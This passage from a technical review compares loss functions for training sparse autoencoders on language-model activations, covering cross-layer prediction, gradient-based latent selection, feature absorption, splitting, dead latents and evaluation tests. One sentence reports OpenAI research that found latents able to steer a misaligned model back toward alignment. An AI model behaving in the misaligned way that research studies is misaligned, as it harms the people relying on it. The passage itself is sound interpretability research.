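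This experiment weighted all targets evenly, so it doesn't show that declaring tasks helps on a language model. The targets were arbitrary patterns of values over groups of 128 tokens, and most of these patterns would mean nothing to a person. About 67 to 69% of random targets became noticeably easier to preserve, and 9 to 10% became noticeably harder. Since an even weighting doesn't change the order of directions in the rank-limited problem, the improvement must come from something that problem leaves out, such as which latents are active on each token.

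Putting the reconstructions into the frozen model gave mixed results. On web text, the KL divergence from the original output was 1 to 2.6% lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on indirect-object identification, where the model has to continue a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna". GPT-2 small normally chooses the right name on 99.7% of these prompts.

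The distortion term did not make individual latents better concept detectors either. Using one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, Deshpande trained classifiers on 113 tasks in 60 groups, with each classifier limited to five latents. Their average score was 0.004 lower with the distortion term, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that read the whole reconstruction did about equally well with both SAEs. The five-latent difference is small and comes from a single pair, but it gives no sign that keeping information readable concentrates it in fewer latents.

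### Predicting the next layer's latents

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, use the latents of the next layer to decide what each dictionary should keep. At layer *t*, an encoder turns the activation $h^{(t)}$ into latents $z^{(t)}$, and a decoder uses them to predict the activation at the next layer, $\hat{h}^{(t+1)}$. Training has two phases:

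1. With 64 active latents, each layer learns to predict the next activation by squared error. The last layer instead learns to reproduce the model's output distribution, using a KL loss.
2. With 32 active latents, training works backward from the last layer, which keeps its KL loss. Each earlier layer learns to predict the next layer's latents.

The second phase passes the predicted activation through the next layer's encoder, which training has already finished and frozen, and compares the result with the latents for the real activation:

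$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \big\|\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\hat{h}^{(t+1)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big) - z^{(t+1)}\big\|_2^2.$$

The output therefore influences every layer indirectly. The last layer learns latents that help reproduce the output, the layer before it learns to predict those latents, and so on back to the first layer. Training doesn't require gradients to pass through the language model's layers. On Gemma-2-2B, it took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs and 50 hours for end-to-end SAEs.

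Kaneko and colleagues tested whether the second phase helps only because it adds training. Their control started from the same first-phase dictionaries for GPT-2 Large and continued to predict activations for the same number of steps, also with 32 active latents. It left 13.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for the sparse-to-sparse method, but its output KL was higher, at 0.068 compared with 0.046. Predicting latents therefore improved output faithfulness but slightly increased squared error.

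They also tried mapping one layer's latents directly to the next layer's, without predicting an activation in between. This made each latent's connections more concentrated, with five latents in the next layer receiving 77% of their total weight, up from 54% with the full method. But output KL, averaged over eight models, was 0.185, compared with 0.048 for the full method and 0.208 for skipping a layer. Concentrated connections between latents are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary describes the model's computation.

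The main comparison is with end-to-end SAEs, which Kaneko and colleagues implemented themselves and trained on the same text. The table shows averages over the eight models. The ablation score is the average rise in KL after removing the one, two, four and eight most active latents.

| | Output KL | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.048 | 0.216 |

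End-to-end SAEs still had the lower KL on Pythia-410M and the higher ablation score on Pythia-160M. In the sparse-to-sparse dictionary for GPT-2 Large, removing the most active latents did 1.52 times as much damage as removing latents of similar magnitude, compared with 1.37 times in the end-to-end dictionary. Magnitude alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

To test steering, Kaneko and colleagues shifted the latents toward positive or negative sentiment, or toward truthful answers. They adjusted the strength of the shifts so that every method changed the output distribution by the same amount. The sparse-to-sparse method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, the exception being sentiment on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, it moved the probability of positive sentiment by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.193 for end-to-end SAEs.

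These are gains in functional relevance, and average output faithfulness also improves. The evidence for pathway faithfulness is weaker. The encoder reads one position at a time, so it has no access to what attention will bring in from other tokens. The loss also depends on the predicted activation only through the next encoder. In the film-review model, the neuron that copies *u* is always zero on real reviews, so real activations never determine how strongly the next encoder should respond to it. If that encoder responds equally to both neurons, the dictionary can put a signal in the idle neuron without increasing the loss. The first phase makes this less likely because it trains the dictionary to predict the real activation.

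### Using gradients to choose latents

One backward pass gives the gradient needed to estimate how much every latent matters. Let *g* be the gradient of the model's output or loss with respect to the activation. Removing a latent with value $z_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ changes that output or loss by about $-z_i(d_i \cdot g)$ when the change to the activation is small.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this gradient estimate with the measured effect of removing single latents in four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a latent had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, while a linear regression of the output on the latent's activity did so in only 17 to 35%. The regression used only activity at the final token, so it predicted no change for latents active only at other tokens,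 which probably explains why it did worse than chance. Guo and colleagues also prove that ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along directions in which the prompts' activations differ, so they generally can't determine the effect of an intervention in another direction.

The simplest use of gradients leaves the SAE unchanged. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked the latents of an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using questions about a passage that the model had answered correctly. Removing the ten latents with the highest average activation left 92% of answers exactly right, compared with 51% after removing the ten with the highest gradient estimates. Steering was much less successful. When they replaced the top ten latents with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave that question's answer 8% of the time with the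 gradient ranking and 4.6% with the activation ranking. OpenAI similarly reports that, in a model that had become misaligned, ranking by attribution found more latents that could steer the model away from misalignment.

Gradients can also affect training. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, modified the TopK step so that it keeps the *k* latents with the highest scores

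$$z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big),$$

where *g* is the gradient of the next-token loss and $\beta$ is 100,000. Suppose one latent has a value of 5 and no effect on the loss, while another has a value of 2 and $|d_i \cdot g|$ = 0.00005. Their scores are 5 and 12, so the smaller latent wins. The training loss is still squared error, but it updates only the selected latents, which biases the dictionary toward influential directions.

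On GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and did slightly less damage to the model's predictions. Adding a latent's direction to the activation raised the probability of the tokens it points toward by, on average, more than five times as much as with TopK SAEs. The strongest latents in both kinds of SAE had similar effects, and most of the difference arose because these SAEs had fewer latents with almost no effect. Olmo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds influential directions instead of producing unnaturally strong ones. Three human raters found the latents about as interpretable as those of TopK SAEs.

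The selection rule has a serious drawback for descriptive faithfulness. The next-token loss depends on the words that actually follow, so which latents are active depends on text the model has not yet read. The activation alone therefore doesn't determine a latent's activity, and that activity can't simply be read as something the model has computed at that point.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use gradients between training runs instead. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Their procedure repeats four steps:

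1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. For each latent in the smallest nested dictionary, compute $|z_i(d_i \cdot g)|$ on many tokens and take the 99th percentile.
3. Select the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy the selected latents' encoder weights into a new SAE and freeze them, but reset all its other weights.

After seven rounds on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two rounds. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around this core. These scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, particularly RAVEL and absorption, but their automated interpretability scores fell sharply when few latents were active. The core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, though a version without the exemption showed similar trends.

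A control core of 197 random encoder directions fell almost entirely out of use during training, whereas the selected core stayed in use. This suggests that the selected directions are useful for reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the gradients were needed to choose them, because a core chosen by activation alone might also have stayed in use. The procedure also selects latents partly for the effect of their decoder directions on the output, then discards those directions. Reconstruction training has to learn new ones, and nothing ensures that they have the same effect.

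### What each weighting can lose

Each method favours some information at the expense of the rest:

| Method | Favours | Puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder-preserving, even weighting | Variables that a new linear predictor can read | Details that the model's fixed weights need |
| Decoder-preserving, declared tasks | Variables in the declared tasks | Low-variance information outside those tasks |
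| Sparse-to-sparse | Whatever predicts the next layer's active latents | Information that those latents omit |
| Gradient-informed TopK | Latents with a large local effect on the loss | Latents that matter only under larger changes |
| Attribution-guided distillation | General latents with frequent, large effects | Rare latents, which may not enter the core |

In the sparse-to-sparse method, omissions can accumulate. If the 32 active latents at one layer omit some information, the second phase does not train earlier layers to keep it, even if the real model carries it forward in the residual stream and uses it later.

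Gradient scores can miss a variable that determines the answer. In the film-review model, a small change in *s* doesn't move the sum of the two neurons across its threshold, so the gradient is zero, although removing *s* flips the answer. Real models have smoother outputs, but Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that these models may also be insensitive to small changes and respond to larger ones. In distillation, because the score is taken at the 99th percentile, a latent active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however strong its effect. The new SAE can still learn such a latent outside the core, but only from scratch.

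The choice of task can also make a real feature look irrelevant. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two features that were both active on the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Weighting reconstruction only toward questions about colour names would have done little to preserve this feature, although the model uses it.

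## How each loss affects splitting, absorption and dead latents

Two dictionaries can keep the same information but divide it differently among their latents, and some divisions make individual latents misleading. In feature absorption, a general latent is inactive on inputs where a more specific latent represents its concept instead. In feature splitting, several narrow latents share one concept. Dead latents, which stay inactive over a long stretch of data, are a separate problem, but they can distort measurements of absorption and splitting.

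### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $w_1$ and "snake" by a perpendicular direction $w_2$, both of length 1. The activation is $w_1$ on most words that start with S and $w_1 + w_2$ on "snake". "Starts with S" is the parent concept and "snake" is its child, because the child never occurs without the parent. Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly:

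| | Active on "sand" | Active on "snake" | Child latent's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate concepts | Parent | Parent and child | $w_2$ |
| Absorption | Parent | Child | $w_1 + w_2$ |

If a text has 60 words that start with S and 10 of them are "snake", the first dictionary needs 70 activations and the second needs 60. A TopK SAE can use the 10 saved activations to reconstruct something else. An L1 penalty also favours absorption. With every decoder direction scaled to length 1, the child's value on "snake" is 1.41 in the second dictionary, so the latents' values sum to 64.1 instead of 70.

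Under an L1 penalty, absorption can develop gradually. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Chanin and others in which a share $\delta$ of the parent's role moves to the child. On "snake", the parent's value falls to $1-\delta$ and the child's direction becomes $w_2 + \delta w_1$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The penalty therefore favors absorption, although this doesn't prove that training always ends in it.

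The same paper reports a case of absorption in a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. A latent that otherwise tracked words starting with S was inactive on "short", and a latent for that particular word was active instead. When the model had to spell the word, removing the "short" latent reduced the correct letter's lead over other letters by more than 6 logits, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. All these tests concerned first letters.

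Absorption is easy to overlook because the inputs that activate the parent latent most strongly still fit its description. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on 95% of words starting with S but misses an arbitrary 5%.

### Splitting with and without a reason

If child latents absorb their parent on every input, no general latent remains, and the result is splitting. For example, an SAE might have latents for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. Each text then activates one latent instead of both a parent and a child. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats splitting and absorption as degrees of the same fault.

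Some splitting may follow distinctions that the model makes, but the training loss can also favour splitting where no such distinctions exist. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which points were scattered randomly around two centres in a 100-dimensional space. Over a wide range of sparsity weights, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction and sparsity loss than the best dictionary of two latents. The extra latents presumably captured some of the scatter.

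### How latents die

When ReLU or TopK sets a latent to zero, small changes to its encoder weights don't affect the loss, so those weights get no gradient. Its decoder direction gets none either, because that gradient is multiplied by the latent's value. A latent that is zero on every input can therefore recover only if other parameters change.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that many latents are already dead before training starts. If $w_i$ is a latent's encoder weights and $\mu$ is the average activation, the latent's value before ReLU or TopK is initially

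$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can make the latent positive. If it is positive but smaller than that of many other latents, the latent may never rank among the top *k*. This happens when some coordinates of the activation are large and nearly constant. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by

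$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random initial weights, they derive the approximate share of dead latents:

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *C* is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The term $t_k$ depends on the share of latents that can be active, and is about 2.42 when 64 of 8,192 latents can be active. At $\gamma$ = 5, the formulas predict that 20% of latents are never positive and 94% never reach the top 64.

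Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with latent death at initialisation in 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for TopK and 0.82 for ReLU. The worst cases were mostly protein and vision models. With the same settings, SAEs had almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

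Latents that are left out of the TopK because other latents have larger values can recover once those values shrink. Latents that are always negative recover only after the SAE's bias learns the average activation, which is slow when the average is large. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, gives dead latents a task of their own. It selects the dead latents with the largest values before TopK and trains them to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the active latents leave:

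$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. A latent that gets better at this may eventually win a place among the top *k*.

AuxK also applies ReLU, so it sends no gradient to latents with negative values. Simon and colleagues found that it mainly keeps other latents from becoming permanently negative during training. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without AuxK and 25% with it. Starting the bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term, kept the share of dead latents near zero.

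Like the other losses, an output loss sends no gradient to inactive latents. AuxK could revive them, but it would train them on reconstruction error, including parts of the error that don't affect later layers. Braun and colleagues did not periodically reset dead latents because it was unclear how such methods affect which features an SAE learns. Training a classifier on the latents can't revive them either, since an inactive latent contributes nothing to the classifier's output. Zhang and McCoy's label loss is an exception because it is applied before the ReLU, where an inactive latent still has a negative value that training can raise.

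### Live latents under each loss

Braun and colleagues count a latent as alive if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens. The table shows how many of the original 46,080 latents were alive after training on GPT-2 small, for SAEs with a similar cross-entropy increase and for SAEs with a similar L0.

| Layer | Similar in | Local | End-to-end | End-to-end with downstream reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
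| 2 | Cross-entropy increase | 41,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 |
| 2 | L0 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | Cross-entropy increase | 26,000 | 22,000 | 15,000 |
| 6 | L0 | 21,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 | Cross-entropy increase | 33,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 10 | L0 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |

For the same damage to the model's predictions, both end-to-end versions used fewer latents than the local SAEs at every layer. But at similar L0, the purely end-to-end SAEs preserved the output better and had more live latents than the local ones at layers 2 and 6. Training on the output loss alone therefore doesn't always reduce the number of live latents.

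The number of live latents also depends on the training settings, so it is a poor estimate of how many features the model has. A higher learning rate left fewer latents alive in all three types of SAE, and up to a point, this barely reduced performance. A larger initial dictionary left more alive.

Outliers probably explain few of the deaths in these SAEs, because $\gamma$ is below 1 for GPT-2. Simon and colleagues note that high learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can kill latents during training even if they all start alive. Some latents may also be rarely active rather than dead. A latent that is active on one token in a million has a 61% chance of not activating in 500,000 tokens. Over 10 million tokens, a threshold used in some other work, the chance is less than 0.01%.

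Braun and colleagues regard having fewer live latents as an advantage when performance is equal, while Simon and colleagues regard dead latents as wasted capacity. Both can be right, depending on why there are fewer live latents. If the output loss lets an SAE drop details that the model doesn't use, fewer latents are enough to preserve the model's output. But if latents die because of a bad starting point, the SAE can miss features it would otherwise have learned. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 captured 73.

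Equal cross-entropy can't tell these cases apart, but reviving the unused latents would show what the dictionary gains from them.

### Why similar directions are weak evidence of splitting

To estimate splitting, Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, among SAEs with a similar cross-entropy increase, the average similarity in the local SAE was 0.166 higher than in the purely end-to-end SAE and 0.04 higher than in the end-to-end SAE with downstream reconstruction. They take this as a sign that the local SAE splits features more, but acknowledge that similar directions can have different meanings.

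Split latents can also have very different directions. Suppose the latents for algebra and geometry each combine a shared "mathematics" direction with a specific direction of their own, and all three directions are perpendicular. If the shared and specific parts are equally long, the latents' cosine similarity is 0.5, but if the specific part is three times as long, it is only 0.1. Absorption also raises similarity. In the "snake" example, it raises the similarity between the parent and child directions from 0 to 0.71.

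The measure is even harder to interpret for purely end-to-end SAEs. Their loss hardly constrains the parts of a direction that later layers ignore, so two latents could have nearly the same effect on the output while pointing in different directions. Braun and colleagues also found that, within each type of SAE, dictionaries with fewer live latents tended to have more similar directions. This would be surprising if similarity mainly reflected splitting. They suspect similarity depends more on sparsity or output performance.

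Inspecting the latents gives more mixed evidence. Braun and colleagues picked out several groups of latents at layer 6 from a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions. One group, which predicted sentence-opening words such as "Moreover" and "However", contained 67 latents from the local SAE and 3 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The local SAE also had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the other SAE's latents covered broader contexts. But another group, mostly active on the marker between documents, contained 2 latents from the local SAE and 48 from the SAE with downstream reconstruction. The downstream losses may therefore change which concepts an SAE splits, as well as how much it splits overall.

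### What a downstream loss can change

An output loss can remove one cause of splitting. In the example with two clusters, suppose the model's output depends only on which cluster a point belongs to. Two latents are then enough to preserve the output, and extra latents for the scatter reduce the reconstruction loss but not the KL divergence.

The output loss doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. The two "snake" dictionaries produce the same reconstruction, so every later activation and the output are also the same. Squared error, KL divergence and downstream reconstruction error are therefore equal for both, and the sparsity constraint still favours absorption. The same applies to any loss that depends on the latents only through the reconstruction, including the decoder-preserving loss. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs scored worse on absorption than SAEs that used the output loss only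 at the end of training.

A label loss is computed directly from the latents, so it can distinguish between the two dictionaries, but often it doesn't. If the label is "starts with S", a linear classifier can give positive weight to both the parent and the child and be right with either dictionary. If the classifier can use only the parent, absorption makes it miss "snake", so the label loss penalizes absorption. AlignSAE's loss does something similar by training the correct slot to be the most active. These losses discourage absorption only for the concepts that the labels cover.

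Labels that relate one text to another can also discourage absorption. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on embeddings of medical questions and passages, with a loss that makes the latents of a question similar to those of its relevant passages. Suppose a question about kidney disease activates only a parent latent, and a relevant passage is about kidney stones. If the passage activates both parent and child equally, its latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the question's. If the child has absorbed the parent, the passage activates only the child, so the similarity is zero and the loss is higher.

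In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, latents for "kidney stones" and "kidney disease" were both active on a question about kidney stones and on the top-ranked passage. This is a desirable result, but a single example can't show that the label loss caused it.

### How dead latents can hide absorption

When Karvonen and colleagues first released SAEBench, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other types. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. They believe a high share of dead latents had made the original absorption scores look low.

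Absorption requires a live child latent. If the latent for "snake" is dead, the parent "starts with S" latent has to stay active on "snake" for the dictionary to reconstruct the S direction. A dictionary whose only live latent is "starts with S" would have no absorption, but it would lack nearly every other feature.

This matters for task-supervised dictionaries because some keep very few latents. In Le Bail and colleagues' tests, ClassifSAE kept 20 concepts and set all other latents to zero. A low absorption score for those 20 might mean only that the dictionary has no latents for specific words. Absorption could also be harder to detect once the other latents are removed, because a latent outside the reserved group can take over part of a reserved latent's role during training if the label loss doesn't prevent it. Removing the outside latent doesn't restore the lost part of that role, but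 it does remove the evidence of what caused the loss. ClassifSAE's activation-rate penalty also favours splitting.

Small dictionaries are also prone to what Shi and colleagues call hedging, which an absorption score would not detect. Hedging occurs when a latent merges correlated features because there are too few latents to represent them separately. In the film-review dictionary with a single latent for the star rating, for example, that latent's decoder direction also included favourable wording.

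A fair comparison should therefore match dictionaries by number of live latents and use parent and child concepts that both have live latents. Published counts don't always allow this. Bouchacourt and Brison scored 2,379 of the 3,072 latents in one SAE, but they excluded latents active on too few texts, so the rest may be rare or dead. Dead latents probably don't explain the poor absorption scores of Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs, because they should make the scores look better.

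### Structural remedies

Other methods reduce absorption and splitting without labels or an output loss. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, use nested dictionaries. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "snake". On the word "snake", this dictionary leaves a squared error of 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active, because it reconstructs $w_1$, and an error of 2 if the latent is inactive, because it reconstructs nothing. The nested loss therefore penalises absorption even when the full dictionary reconstructs the word exactly.

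*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder by allowing a child latent to be active only when its assigned parent is active. Representing "snake" then takes two active latents, and replacing the parent with the child can't reduce that to one. On GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. But Cao and colleagues report more dead latents than in other SAEs, which might account for part of the improvement in absorption.

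Two latents can also be active together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found a latent for political words such as "Republican" that was active only when a latent for times of day and days of the week was weakly active. They therefore also check whether both latents' decoder directions align with a classifier for the child concept, and they acknowledge that some pairs in their trees fail this test.

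Jin and colleagues' consistency penalty, C2R, leaves the architecture unchanged and compares latents across a batch of inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\big(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\big).$$

Here *n* is the number of latents, $Z_i$ contains latent *i*'s values on every input in the batch, and *j*(*i*) is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent *i*'s. The weight $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between these two directions, or zero if that is negative.

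In the example with 60 words, the sum of the two norms is $\sqrt{60}+\sqrt{10}$, or 10.9, when the concepts are separate, and $\sqrt{50}+\sqrt{20}$, or 11.5, with full absorption. The sum is therefore lower when the concepts are separate, whereas the L1 penalty is lower with full absorption. The norms alone would still favour some absorption, since their sum is lowest when about 31% of the parent's role has moved to the child. The weight corrects this here by making the penalty zero when the two directions are perpendicular. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee considers only the norms, so it is conditional. Its condition held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they examined.

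The penalty was tested on Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active. The baseline, Batch TopK, sets the number of active latents for a whole batch instead of each input. OrtSAE is another method that penalises similar decoder directions. The table shows averages over five training runs, with confidence intervals for the first two measures.

| | Absorption | Latents per first letter | Nearest-neighbour similarity | KL score |
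|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

The KL score is the share of the damage caused by zeroing the activation that is avoided by using the reconstruction instead. C2R reduced absorption by about two thirds without worsening output faithfulness. Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption further, but left about 8% more KL divergence than C2R. Dead latents probably don't explain C2R's result, because it kept more than 99% of its latents in use.

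The evidence on splitting is much weaker, since the confidence intervals overlap. Nearest-neighbour similarity fell by 70% with C2R, but the number of latents per letter hardly changed. Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption than C2R even though their directions were more similar. Both results are further reasons not to use similarity to measure splitting or absorption.

These methods address the incentive for absorption more directly than an output loss does, but they don't select features that matter more to the model. On RAVEL, which tests interventions on facts, C2R scored about the same as Batch TopK. Shi and colleagues also point out that Matryoshka training supplies a hierarchy in advance, so its presence doesn't show that the model uses one.

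### When absorption may not be an error

Calling absorption an error assumes that the model has a general variable such as "starts with S". Shi and colleagues raise a similar issue for merged latents. A model may itself merge correlated features, and a dictionary that also merges them would then describe the model correctly, even though it disagrees with a list of the true features.

The same argument applies to absorption. Two models could have the same activations, $w_1$ on "sand" and $w_1 + w_2$ on "snake", but use them differently. In the first, the next layer uses $w_1$ to detect the first letter of both words. In the second, one neuron responds to words that start with S except "snake", and another responds only to "snake". The absorbing dictionary misdescribes the first model but matches the variables that the second one computes. A first-letter classifier can't distinguish the two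 models because their activations are identical.

Absorption leaves output and pathway faithfulness intact even in the first model, because the reconstruction is exact, but the description of the parent latent is wrong. If someone removed that latent to stop the model from identifying words that start with S, the model could still identify the first letter of "snake".

Evidence from the Gemma example suggests that absorption was a real error there. Removing the "short" latent no longer affected spelling once the researchers had removed the classifier's S direction from that latent. The model was therefore using the general S direction on "short", even though the latent for that direction was inactive. This evidence covers one latent in one dictionary, and absorption elsewhere may have a different explanation.

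## Tests that separate faithful features from useful ones

Researchers needed an intervention on Gemma-2-2B to show that absorption was a real error there. They judge dictionaries by many other tests, and a dictionary can pass several of them without describing the model correctly. The weakest tests check only the model's output. Stronger ones check a specific prediction about a latent, compare dictionaries with each other or with random ones, or use data whose true features are known.

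### Substitution and ablation

Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions tests output faithfulness, or pathway faithfulness if researchers also compare the later activations. Ablating a latent, or setting it to zero, tests functional relevance. In the film-review model, a latent that tracks the star rating, which the model doesn't use, can pass both tests because its decoder direction also carries the favourable wording. A large ablation effect shows that later layers respond to a latent's decoder direction, but the latent's description can still be wrong.

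### The indirect-object study

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used labels to build a reference dictionary, then compared SAEs with it. They used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John threw a ball to".

Three attributes describe each prompt: the indirect object (Mary, the right answer), the subject (John, the repeated name), and which of the two comes first. Kevin Wang and others had earlier traced the task to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, and others pass on its identity and position, which makes a last group of heads ignore that name and copy the other one to the output.

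For each head, the supervised dictionary has one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where this is true, minus the overall average $\bar{a}$:

$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO = Mary}] - \bar{a}, \qquad \hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}.$$

Every reconstruction therefore uses exactly three features, each at a fixed strength. Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts, without gradient training. If an activation contains no linear information about an attribute, that attribute's vectors approach zero as the number of prompts grows.

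Simple averages work here because the three attributes vary independently. They would fail on the film reviews, where the star rating *t* matches the favourable wording *s* 95% of the time. The vector for "five stars" would be (0.45, 0.5, 0), with almost as much wording as rating. Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression for correlated attributes, but regression could separate rating from wording only if someone had labelled the wording as well.

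### Three tests and their results

To measure performance, Makelov and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged about 3.3 on their prompts. They applied three tests to groups of heads that do the same job:

- Sufficiency and necessity: the model should still do the task with reconstructions in place of the activations. It should fail when it gets only the average activation plus the part that the dictionary missed.
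- Control: swapping features should change one attribute and leave the others alone. The edited model's prediction should match its prediction when given the real activation from a prompt with that one attribute changed.
- Interpretability: the prompts that activate a latent should match a description such as "the indirect object is Mary", and edits that use latents chosen by their descriptions should work.

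Suppose that using only the average activation lowers the logit difference from 3.3 to 0.3, and that adding back what the dictionary missed raises it to 0.9. The missed part restores 0.6 of the lost 3.0, or a fifth of the effect, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

SAE latents have no labels, so for each edit a search picks a few latents to remove and a few to add, to bring the activation as close as possible to the real one from the changed prompt. An SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could produce any edit by swapping one latent for another, without separating the attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

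The study used some SAEs trained on prompts from the task and others trained on general web text, all by reconstruction, without a label loss. The table combines its main editing results with those from the first version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024).

| Dictionary | Trained on | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled task prompts | Over 80% agreement with the real change, swapping one feature for another |
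| TopK and gated SAEs | Task prompts | Competitive with the supervised dictionary, changing two latents |
| L1 SAE | Task prompts | Markedly worse than the supervised dictionary |
| L1 SAE | Web text | Often needed 32 or more latents to have a clear effect |
| L1 SAE with random, frozen decoder directions | Task prompts | About as poor as the L1 SAE trained on web text |

The 80% figure excludes edits to the subject, because the prediction there was often right without any edit. The L1 SAEs trained on task prompts did well on sufficiency and necessity but gave weak control, so good substitution results did not guarantee useful latents.

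TopK SAEs trained on general text also fell short in a smaller test. A four-layer model was given a story about a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, then had to name both. Replacing the whole activation with one from a story about another animal made the model favour the new animal 77% of the time. Editing supervised features did so 73% of the time, and changing up to eight SAE latents did so less often. The strong TopK result on the indirect-object task may therefore depend on training the SAE on the task's own prompts.

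### Occlusion and over-splitting

One of two faults that Makelov and colleagues found in the SAEs trained on task prompts is occlusion, where a slightly stronger attribute crowds out a weaker one. In one attention head, the activation carried the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet in the most successful setting, the SAE had a latent that matched reasonably well for 85% of the indirect objects and only 10% of the subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, SAEs found more of the subjects.

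Both names mattered about equally to the output, so the occlusion comes from squared error favoring high variance. A loss on the output or on labels for the subject could correct it, which is an argument for downstream losses.

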